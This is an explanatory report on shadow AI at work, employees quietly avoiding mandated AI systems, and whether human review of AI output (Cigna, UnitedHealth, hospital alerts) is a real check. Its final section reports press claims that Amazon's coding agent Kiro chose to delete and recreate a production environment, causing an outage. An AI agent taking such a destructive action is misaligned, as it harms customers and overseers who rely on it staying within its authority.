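Freelancers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for those whose reliance was private. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without improving them. They were no better at telling when the AI was right, so by switching less often they gave up some good advice.

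Another group learned that the specialist had been assured that every candidate had a strong record. Visibility still reduced their reliance on AI by just as much. Almog also asked the freelancers which of their qualities the firm should praise in public feedback. More than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgment when the feedback would also reveal how much they had relied on AI. They seem to have worried more about looking unsure of themselves than about looking lazy.

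Their worry had some basis. Almog later had returning freelancers rate one another and based their pay only on the accuracy of the person they ended up with. The freelancers still gave lower ratings to people who relied on AI. Accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a person's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did.

Unlike in most shadow AI, the employer in Almog's experiment supplied the AI, and the freelancers couldn't hide their use of it, only reduce it. The job also lasted about half an hour. But the experiment does show that visibility alone can reduce the use of an approved tool, even when using the tool improves the result that the evaluator is supposed to reward.

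The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that people who disclose AI use lose some trust, but those who hide it and are exposed later lose more. That risk may not change many decisions. Even if exposure did $500 of damage to the reputation of the employee in the table, instead of $20, hidden use would still be worth about $130 a month to her, because she expects to be discovered only 2% of the time.

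An employee's trust in her manager probably affects whether she discloses her AI use more than the size of the penalty does. *Why Hide AI Use?*, a study of marketing staff, links silence about AI to low trust in management and warns that silence can seem safer where managers encourage AI informally but the rules are unclear. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* describes a similar problem for consultants, whose clients are paying for their expertise and may question it if they learn a chatbot helped.

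### Bans, blocking and monitoring

Some employees obey restrictions. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023, when many employers restricted ChatGPT. Some workers thought ChatGPT could save them time but didn't plan to use it. The main reasons they gave were employer restrictions and a lack of training, and few mentioned a fear of becoming redundant.

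The survey included an experiment in which a random group of workers saw expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their jobs. They became more optimistic about it, but two weeks later they were no more likely to have used it than those who hadn't seen the estimates. Something other than ignorance of the benefits was therefore holding people back. Employer restrictions are a plausible explanation, although some workers may cite them as an excuse for not having tried it yet.

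These answers come from people who didn't plan to use the tool, so they can't show how many others ignored the restrictions. Many of the papers that Klotz and colleagues reviewed advise against a complete ban on shadow IT, because it would deprive the firm of useful innovation and discourage employees. They make an exception for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. A narrow ban, such as one on putting patient records into public chatbots, is also easier to justify to the people who must obey it, and the findings on moral beliefs suggest this matters.

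Blocking a website, unlike banning it, makes the tool harder to reach without relying on fear of punishment. Haag and Eckhardt expect blocking to backfire. If employees turned to an unapproved tool because the official one got in the way of their work, a block is another obstacle and may drive them to hide what they do. They offered this as a prediction for other researchers to test.

Under the formulas, whether blocking works probably depends on how good the employee's alternatives are. Suppose that blocking doubles the cost of hiding to $80, because she now has to use her own phone, and cuts the chance of discovery to 0.5%, because her phone isn't on the company network. Hidden use is still worth about $115 a month to her. The firm has made the tool less attractive but lost its view of the traffic, from which it might have learned what kind of data was leaving. The block would probably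 work on an employee who has no good alternative or gains little from the tool.

Monitoring raises the chance of discovery, which is the only change in the table that stops the employee from using AI altogether. But Klotz and colleagues note that employees can get around technical monitoring, and list less intrusive ways to find unapproved tools, such as employee surveys, help desk requests and scans of the software on company laptops. In Germany, monitoring software may also need the works council's consent.

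A firm can use the same logs to learn which tools handle its data or to judge the people who use them. Almog's results suggest that if appraisers can see how much each person relies on AI, some employees will give up help that improves their work. Others may move to a tool that leaves no log. Keeping the logs from appraisers should reduce this problem if employees believe the firm is doing so, but many at Amazon apparently didn't believe a similar assurance.

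Someone also has to act on the logs. Haag and Eckhardt observe that IT managers may largely ignore open use of unapproved tools when enforcing the official one isn't worth it. A department head who needs the extra output has even less reason to look. The 20% chance of discovery in the table therefore depends on managers as well as software, and those managers may prefer not to know.

Security staff who want stricter enforcement often cite the cost of data breaches. Comparing breach costs at firms with high and low unapproved AI use gives only weak evidence of the benefit of a ban, because firms with many unapproved tools may have poor security in general, and a firm can count only the unapproved tools it has found. These comparisons also include only firms that have had a breach, so they don't show whether unapproved AI makes breaches more likely. Suppose a breach costs $5 million at firms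 with little unapproved AI and $5.5 million at firms with a lot. If both kinds of firm have a 2% chance of a breach each year, the difference in expected cost is $10,000 a year. If unapproved AI also doubles the chance of a breach to 4%, the difference is $120,000 a year.

### Approved tools and amnesties

In the Danish survey, workers whose employers provided a company chatbot used chatbots more, but Humlum and Vestergaard didn't measure whether these workers stopped using other tools. Employees may use both, for example if the company version is slower or refuses certain tasks.

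In a laboratory experiment on earlier software, cited by Klotz and colleagues, people who used an unapproved system found the official one just as useful as non-users did. The experimenters concluded that improving the official system probably wouldn't stop people from using others. This contradicts the simple explanation that employees turn to shadow IT because the official tool is bad. But it is only one experiment, and its official tool was at least usable. Many employees in 2024 had no official chatbot, so an approved one would fill a gap for them.

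Approved use also seems to bring more checking. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about new tasks that chatbots had created. About 35% of the AI-related ones were quality review or work on ethics and compliance, and ethics and compliance tasks were especially common among workers whose employers had trained them. Training may have taught people to check, or employers that worry about errors may provide more training. Either way, a firm can assign this work only for AI use it knows about.

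An amnesty invites employees to report unapproved tools without punishment. No experiment seems to have tested one for AI, but the employee in the table shows why a promise not to punish her isn't enough. Using her tool secretly is worth about $140 a month to her. If she reports it and the firm lets her keep it, using it openly is worth $180 a month. If the firm takes it away, she gets nothing. She should therefore report it only if she thinks the chance of keeping it is above 78%.

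What happens to reported tools therefore matters as much as the amnesty. *Leaving the Shadow* examined 27 shadow IT systems through 35 interviews and found that, after discovering a system, firms phased it out, replaced it, handed it to the IT department, or left it with the business unit under open management. The last two outcomes let employees keep what they had built. A replacement may also satisfy them if it is good enough.

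If the firm gives the employee an approved tool worth $170 whenever it takes away her unapproved one, she does better by coming forward, whatever the firm decides. She would have switched to the approved tool even without an amnesty, but would have had no reason to mention the old one. The amnesty would then mainly help the firm find out which data has already left the company.

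## How employees quietly avoid AI systems they are told to use

Some employees hide the AI they use. Others have orders to use an AI system and quietly avoid it, which they can do in four ways:

- Non-use: they leave the system alone and work as before.
- Sham use: they open the system, or say they use it, but decide as before. Padding a query count to meet a usage target is one version of this.
- Steering: they enter data that push the system toward the result they want, or that keep something out of sight.
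- Overriding: they read the output and decide otherwise.

Firms often let employees override AI systems, and an override can be exactly the human review that a control requires. Avoidance can therefore defeat AI oversight or provide it, and an executive will struggle to tell which. Suppose an insurer requires claims handlers to consider the payout its software recommends for each claim.

| What the handler does | What the records contain | Why they mislead an executive |
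|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the recommendation | A decision on every claim | Many of her decisions match the software's anyway |
| Opens each recommendation, then decides as before | A complete log of views | A careful reader would leave the same log |
| Describes the damage in words that she knows will raise the payout | A recommendation that she accepted | She and the software seem to agree |
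| Overrides the recommendation | An accurate count of overrides | The count doesn't show whether she was right |

### One-euro leads at a telecoms company

Steering is hardest to detect when the managers who should catch it take part. *Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016) draws on 24 months of research at a large telecoms company, including 77 interviews and 85 hours of observation. The company's account managers, who looked after business customers, had to record every sales opportunity in a customer database. The database wasn't AI, but companies build predictive models on such data.

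The company wanted a lead for every customer in every product group, and a report listed the gaps. Account managers had to explain their gaps to their bosses, so some entered fake leads worth one euro, which the software counted as real.

Account managers understated big deals because a lead worth €1 million attracted managers and specialists who wanted a share of it. An account manager might enter such a lead at €100,000 and correct the figure later. The system counted 40% of a lead's value toward forecast revenue, so the forecast was €360,000 too low until the correction. Account managers also understated a customer's potential when the company was about to set their sales targets, and overstated it when the company wanted to see many customers developing.

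Some account managers heard that they should make the figures look better for head office. According to one manager at the company, salespeople and their bosses discussed the real data among themselves and entered different data into the system so that headquarters would leave them alone. Signed contracts and invoices were much harder to distort, so a firm can use them to check records that are easier to distort, for example by comparing last year's leads with the orders that followed.

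### Sham use that helped the other side win

In the same department, account managers were later replaced by a system they had pretended to use. Pachidi's thesis *Crunching the numbers* (2016) covers both episodes, and *Make Way for the Algorithms* (2021), which she wrote with three co-authors, analyzes the second.

*Wrenching changes* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2020) describes a company where about 100 account managers sold to business customers through personal contact, including frequent lunches, sporting events and keeping up with customers' families. Data scientists who knew little about selling then introduced algorithms that predicted customers' needs from large historical datasets. The account managers said they were using the predictions to find sales opportunities, but they mostly carried on as before.

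The data scientists knew this, but they hid how little the account managers used the new approach and told management that it was a great success. Management heard this good news and no complaints from the account managers, so it fully adopted the approach, and the account managers became redundant.

In Sialkot, cutters disparaged a die that worked. Here, opponents of the technology helped to promote it, and management had no real evidence that using it led to more sales than lunches did. Both groups with inside knowledge had a reason to say that it was working. If management had tried to compare the sales of account managers who followed the predictions with those of account managers who didn't, it would have found that hardly any followed them.

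The study covers one company and relies on interviews and observation. It did not measure how accurate the algorithms' predictions were, and they may have been good. Management might have cut the jobs even if the account managers had objected openly. But the case shows that pretending to use a system is a risky way to wait for it to go away, because the pretense can look like proof that the system works.

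### Scores that judges and journalists ignored

Employees can more easily get away with not using a system when their jobs give them a lot of discretion. The sociologist Angèle Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, then gathered information on three American criminal courts and one French one. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) summarizes her findings.

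The newsrooms had software that showed how many people were reading each article and for how long. Editorial managers had it installed on every computer and encouraged writers to follow the numbers. Writers in some newsrooms didn't, and a few avoided the software on principle. The courts had tools that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend or miss a court date, but many judges and prosecutors didn't use them.

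Christin calls the strategies she saw foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Only open critique gives a manager something to examine. A former prosecutor, for example, told her that a scoring tool is "only as good as the input", and that the input was controversial. A court can investigate that objection, but it has nothing to investigate when a judge silently skips the score. Executives also had little reason to look for this avoidance, since they liked to describe their organizations as modern and data-driven. The software was therefore decoupled from daily practice, as written policies can be.

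In a study of police and courts, Brayne and Christin found foot-dragging and attempts to obscure data. They trace the resentment behind both to fears of losing skills and being watched more closely by managers. They also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organization rather than removing it. For instance, if a clerk can choose how to classify an old offense, the score that reaches the judge reflects the clerk's judgment even though it appears to be purely calculated.

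Fieldwork like this is good at uncovering behavior that people would leave out of a survey. It can't show how common the behavior is.

### Doctors who disagree with an alert

Hospitals have better counts, because their software often records what happens after an alert. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, and attributes this to "alert fatigue", the habit of ignoring alerts when there are too many. Override rates for newer predictive AI seem to be lower. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviews 50 studies, four of which reported override rates, from 12% to 38%. Most of the 50 did not report how clinicians used the tool, so these four may not be typical.

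An override rate doesn't show whether the person or the software was right. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) tried to find out at an American health system. Its software alerted hospital doctors when it estimated that a patient had at least a 25% risk of dying, so that the doctors could discuss the goals of further treatment with the patient. Doctors could record whether they agreed. Between December 2020 and December 2024, they answered 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them, or about 290.

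The researchers compared two ways to narrow the list of high-risk patients. One kept only patients for whom the doctor had agreed with the alert. The other ignored the doctors and raised the software's threshold from 25% to 50%. Both scored about 0.55 to 0.57 at predicting who would die within 30 days, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors' judgment therefore added little, but the software did no better. Every patient had already crossed the 25% threshold, so the easy cases had been excluded.

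Relying on the doctors identified more of the patients who later died than the other method did, but it also included more patients who survived and was less accurate overall. Saleska and colleagues think including too many patients may be the better error here, since a missed patient may die without anyone having asked what they wanted.

Doctors who agreed with an alert were much more likely to document such a conversation or refer the patient to palliative care. Some of this difference is probably because doctors agree with alerts about the patients who most need that help. The figures also leave out alerts that doctors never answered, although ignoring an alert is the quietest way to avoid it.

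### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The strongest evidence that overriding an algorithm can do harm comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and reasoning. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green for high potential (48% of applicants), yellow for moderate (32%) or red for low (20%). Recruiting managers saw the rating but could still hire whom they liked.

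Different locations started using the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Employees hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. This matters to these employers because the median employee left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at about 91,000 hires by 445 managers who had the test results. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or hired a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

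Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which suggests that the exceptions were not based on useful information from interviews. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. At locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above the average, the test's benefit fell from just over 25% to about 9%.

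To check whether managers had noticed something wrong with particular green applicants, the researchers looked at applicants who were passed over for someone with a worse score but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be chance. Managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work either. At the six firms with data on output per hour, exceptions weren't associated with higher output.

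The researchers couldn't see job offers, so if every green applicant turned a job down and a manager then hired a yellow one, they would count that hire as an exception. The result held when they looked only at pools with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it. The study didn't randomly assign some managers to make more exceptions, though, so other differences between managers could still matter.

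The result may also not apply to other jobs. These recruiters rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from bad choices. A team leader hiring for skilled work might know more. The data also can't separate prejudice from honest misjudgment.

### When an override protects

Adam Hart, an emergency department nurse in Nevada, had good reason to distrust his hospital's AI system. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids at once, but the patient was on dialysis, so her body would have struggled to get rid of the extra fluid. The AI Incident Database's entry on the article records that a clinician intervened before the alert led to harm.

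This is one anecdote, and the alert may well have been right about the sepsis. The danger came from applying the standard treatment to a patient it didn't suit. Hart could see this, but the charge nurse was ready to overlook it because of the alert. There were also broader reasons to doubt sepsis alerts. Hospitals had widely adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a large maker of hospital software, before evaluations showed that it was less accurate than Epic had advertised.

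Whether overriding pays depends on how much each kind of mistake costs, as well as on how often people are right. Let v be the share of overrides that are right, G what a right one saves and C what a wrong one costs. Overriding pays on balance when

v · G > (1 − v) · C, or v > C / (G + C).

In hiring, a bad exception costs roughly as much as a good one gains, so a manager should be right at least half the time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claims handler wastes $30 of work when she rejects a sound draft and saves $400 when she rejects a faulty one. She needs to be right only about 7% of the time to break even. If nine of her ten rejections are wrong, she costs the insurer $270 and saves it $400, but a manager who looked only at her accuracy might think she was sabotaging the system.

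### What the surveys of refusal and sabotage counted

Lichtenberg's *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (April 2026) reported in its headline that 80% of white-collar workers "outright refuse" mandates to adopt AI. The figure comes from a survey by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP that sells tools for guiding employees through other software. The survey covered 2,050 office and hybrid workers and 1,700 senior leaders in 14 countries, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees, according to WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026).

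In the survey, 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand at least once in the past 30 days, and another 33% hadn't used AI at all. Together that is 87%, which the article rounds down to "roughly eight in 10".

Neither the 54% nor the 33% measures refusal. The 54% includes anyone who used AI for a hundred tasks that month but wrote one difficult email without it. Lichtenberg notes that, according to WalkMe's report, the 33% weren't resisting AI but hadn't been reached. These workers had the least training and support. The published results also don't separate workers whose employer required AI from those who were free to ignore it, so they can't show how many avoided AI they were told to use. The survey supports only the claim that a third of workers at large companies weren't using AI and most of the others sometimes worked without it.

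Employees who avoided AI may have had good reason. In WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), a survey of 2,037 Americans who use AI at work, half said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. About 28% said they had pretended to know AI in a meeting, down from 45% a year earlier. That suggests some people also pretend to use AI, although pretending to understand a tool isn't the same as pretending to use it.

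The other well-known figure is that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admit to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. It comes from a survey of 2,400 people by Writer, which sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Half of the sample were top executives, a quarter were managers and a quarter had no managerial role, according to Writer (2026). All of them used AI at work, according to Writer's press release (2026), so the survey excluded anyone who refused to use AI at all.

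Writer's 29% figure for "sabotage" covers a wide range of behavior. Law (2026) lists deliberately producing poor output to discredit the technology, which fits the word, but also refusing to use required platforms and putting company data into public AI tools. Fortune (2026) and IAPP also include using unapproved tools. In WalkMe's survey, at least 45% of workers had done this in the past month, so it could account for the entire 29%. Employees who use an unapproved chatbot because it is better than the official one are breaking a rule, but that doesn't mean they are trying to stop AI.

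EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* reports that the share of Generation Z workers undermining or sabotaging their company's AI plans rose from 41% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. The 2026 sample included about 480 people from that generation, so the three-point rise could easily be chance. The article also reports that 76% of executives see the sabotage as a serious threat. Writer and WalkMe both sell help with AI adoption, so both gain if executives believe this.

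### How a firm can tell sabotage from a warning

Logs don't record motives, but a firm can often decide what to do without knowing them. It can take a sample of overrides, mix in cases where employees accepted the output, and have someone judge them all without knowing which is which. If the overrides are mostly right, or the right ones do more good than the wrong ones do harm, the firm should look for a fault in the system. If overrides make results worse, as in the hiring study, the firm can limit them or show managers how their exceptions turned out. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, also recommends tracking override patterns and patient outcomes together after launch.

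The pattern of disagreement is also informative. The doctors studied by Saleska and colleagues disagreed more often about younger patients, less severe illness and certain diagnoses, including COVID-19. When the program began in December 2020, a model could have learned very little about COVID-19 from past records. Disagreement concentrated on a plausible weakness like this looks like a warning, even if the doctors are sometimes wrong. Self-interest seems a more likely explanation when people disagree about every kind of case but only those whose jobs the system threatens do so.

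These checks work because an override leaves a record. Non-use often leaves no record, while sham use and steering leave false ones. A firm should therefore want open disagreement to be easier than silent avoidance. If employees have to talk to their boss when they reject a recommendation, they will find it easier to accept the recommendation and work around it.

There is little evidence on the effects of letting employees object openly. The mortality alerts show that doctors will record disagreement when the software prompts them for it. But the health system didn't compare these doctors with others who had no such option, so we can't tell whether having it made them less likely to ignore alerts.

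*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. About a third tended to resist AI alerts, and these nurses felt the least psychological safety, or confidence that they could speak up without suffering for it. This fits the idea that people resist more when they can't object, but the nurses were surveyed only once, so the results can't show that one caused the other, and the survey asked about intentions, not actions. Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with the intention to override, so sending fewer useless alerts might help more than giving nurses a better way to complain about them.

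A channel also needs to reach someone who can change the system, as it did at the online grocer Dingdong Maicai. Open complaints at the telecoms company might have achieved nothing, but management would at least have heard from a group with a reason to point out that nobody had shown the algorithms to work.

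## When human review of AI output is a real check and when it is a formality

Reviewers' freedom to reject an AI system's output helps only if they can tell when it is wrong. To do that, they need enough time for each case, the information the decision depends on, and the skill to judge it. They also need the authority to reject the output and no penalty for doing so. The EU AI Act's oversight duty names most of these conditions, but executives can remove any of them through ordinary budget and staffing decisions without mentioning review.

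| What a reviewer needs | A decision that removes it |
|---|---|
| Time | Executives triple the volume of AI drafts and hire no more reviewers |
| Information | To save money, IT builds a screen that shows the AI's summary but not the customer's file |
| Skill | The firm replaces experienced staff with cheaper recruits who have never decided such a case themselves |
| Authority to refuse | A reorganization puts the reviewers under the manager whose output they check, and she must approve each rejection |
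| No penalty for refusing | A department pays bonuses for closed cases, and a rejected case takes far longer to close |

Lost skill probably takes the longest of these to restore. People learn to judge claims by deciding them, so a firm that gives this work to software also stops training its future reviewers.

### Seconds per case

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on 300 cases has 72 seconds for each. If AI triples the volume to 900 and the firm hires nobody, she has 24 seconds per case.

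A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute can read about 290 words in 72 seconds and fewer than 100 in 24 seconds. A 2,000-word claim file takes her more than eight minutes, so she could read only 43 whole files a day. The firm would need 21 such reviewers to read all 900 daily files.

With one reviewer, the firm has to choose between glancing at every draft and reading a few properly. As a made-up example, suppose 2% of the drafts, or 18 a day, contain a serious error, and a full reading catches 80% of these errors while a glance catches 10%.

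| How she spends the six hours | Errors caught per day, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Glances at all 900 drafts | 1.8 |
| Reads 43 files chosen at random | 0.7 |
| Reads the 43 riskiest files, if these contain half of the errors | 7.2 |

Reading the riskiest files catches four times as many errors as glancing at every file. This approach works only if someone can tell in advance which files are risky, and it requires the board to stop claiming that a person reviews every decision. The firm should also review a few files chosen at random to estimate how many errors are in the files nobody reads.

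### Ratings for speed and for agreement

Suppose a reviewer must spend ten minutes writing down her reasons each time she rejects a draft. At 72 seconds a case, one rejection takes about as long as eight approvals. If she rejects ten drafts a day, she has 52 seconds left for each of her 300 cases instead of 72. A manager who rates reviewers on cases closed will rank her below a colleague who approves everything.

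Such extra work seems to affect what reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. Requiring participants to correct each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who were keen on it. The participants had no career at stake, so the experiment can't show how strongly professionals would react.

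Some managers may rate reviewers on how often they agree with the system. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees 98% of the time, while one who approves every draft unread scores 100%. To meet a 99% target, a reviewer can reject only nine of 900 drafts, even though 18 are wrong.

Even without a target, a reviewer who cares only about her own rating will object to a draft when

c · r · P > D.

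Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that a draft is wrong, and the firm later re-examines one draft in 20. She will speak up only if the penalty for approving a wrong draft is about 29 times as bad for her as disagreeing with the system. If the firm re-examines half of the drafts, about three times is enough.

Ratings can also make reviewers rely on the system too little, as freelancers in Almog's study did when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

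### Cigna's bulk denials

American courts are now considering how little a doctor can do and still count as having decided a claim. One case concerns PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system the health insurer Cigna uses to review claims. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the system let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) recounts that ProPublica cited documents showing that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

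Cigna told Hilton's publication that PxDx is a simple, industry-standard process for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and that it doesn't use AI or an algorithm. Cigna applies PxDx after treatment, so it says the process doesn't deny anyone care. It also says most patients pay nothing extra. If PxDx only checks whether a test fits a diagnosis, a doctor who opened every file might rarely change the result. But under the plaintiffs' health plans, a medical director was supposed to decide what was medically necessary.

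On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of that requirement. He wrote that it would let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button", which conflicts with the plan's plain language. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025), so he was largely deciding whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would support a claim. He also found that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx, because Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx hadn't handled their claims.

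In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 24 August, Cigna and the two remaining named plaintiffs proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead as a class action. An earlier order sets the trial for 30 November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth is mainly about pressure on the staff who apply a model's predictions to patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a model called nH Predict to estimate how long patients who go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility will need to stay there. The model compares each patient with about six million others in a database.

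The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of their predicted length, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the predictions. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the allegations draw on reporting by the health news site STAT, which cited internal documents for the target. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee who kept one patient longer would have to send another home early to meet it.

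UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. Any case that might end in a denial goes to a medical director, a physician who reviews that patient's clinical information. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

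The plaintiffs' allegation about the target and UnitedHealth's account of the procedure could both be true. A coordinator under pressure to match the prediction can't deny care, but she can choose which patients to approve and which to refer to a physician. How well physicians then protect patients depends on their caseload. A physician with six hours for review would have about 22 minutes per case if each coordinator referred one case a day, but only a little over four minutes if each referred five.

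The plaintiffs infer the best-known number in the complaint, a "90% error rate", from an allegation that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. This does not measure how often the model is wrong, because patients probably appeal when they have a strong case. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that across all private Medicare plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. Nobody re-examined the other 880, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 10% to about 98%. The plaintiffs also say that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source is a study of a different kind of health plan.

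In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The remaining claims depend on whether the company kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict. These documents could show whether staff were free to depart from the tool's prediction, though the public may never see them.

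The order leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. According to a Senate report it cites, UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using the contractor naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, the increase can't be attributed to the model alone. On 1 September the court moved the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing their experts to 14 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, shows no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

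### What a formality is good for

A review that catches almost nothing can still be useful to the organization that requires it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. The policies therefore legitimize flawed systems, because officials can adopt a questionable algorithm on the grounds that a person will have the last word. Green wants agencies, before deploying an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

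Executives could ask the same of a department that wants to introduce a claims model. A weak check is better than none if the firm would have used the model anyway, since even the reviewer who glanced at 900 drafts caught about two errors a day. That argument doesn't hold if the firm approved the model only because a person would check its output.

The reviewer may also take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the system, and this protects the system. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

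The reviewer with 24 seconds per case misses about 16 serious errors a day, so after 250 working days she has approved about 4,000 of them. An investigator who looks into one will find a draft that she approved and an error she could have seen if she had read the file. The decision not to hire more reviewers is recorded separately, in the previous year's budget.

### Amazon's outages and the argument over their cause

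Firms and their critics also argue over whether a person or an AI tool caused an incident. Amazon and the Financial Times have publicly disagreed about this twice.

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour disruption hit AWS Cost Explorer in one region in mainland China. Customers of Amazon's cloud business use the tool to track their spending. According to a newspaper report relayed by GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

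Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon then required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

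In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. Amazon reviewed them at a regular weekly meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note, as quoted by Futurism, also listed new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions.

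According to Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026), the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December disruption? | Engineers let an AI agent act without human intervention | An engineer had permissions that were too broad |
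| Was there a second incident involving AI tools at about that time? | Yes, according to several employees | Not at AWS, but a spokesperson said there was an event elsewhere in the company |
| What part did AI play in the retail outages? | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern going back months | Only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Did Amazon introduce a senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes? | Yes, according to an internal email | No |

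Both sides agree that the engineer involved in December had permissions that were too broad, and that in one of the March incidents an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Some of the other claims conflict less than they seem to. If an engineer follows an AI tool's advice but types the change himself, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The briefing note covered several months, while Amazon's statement was about the few outages reviewed at the meeting. The deletion is harder to interpret. Someone may have deleted the sentence because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong, and comparing the two versions doesn't show which.

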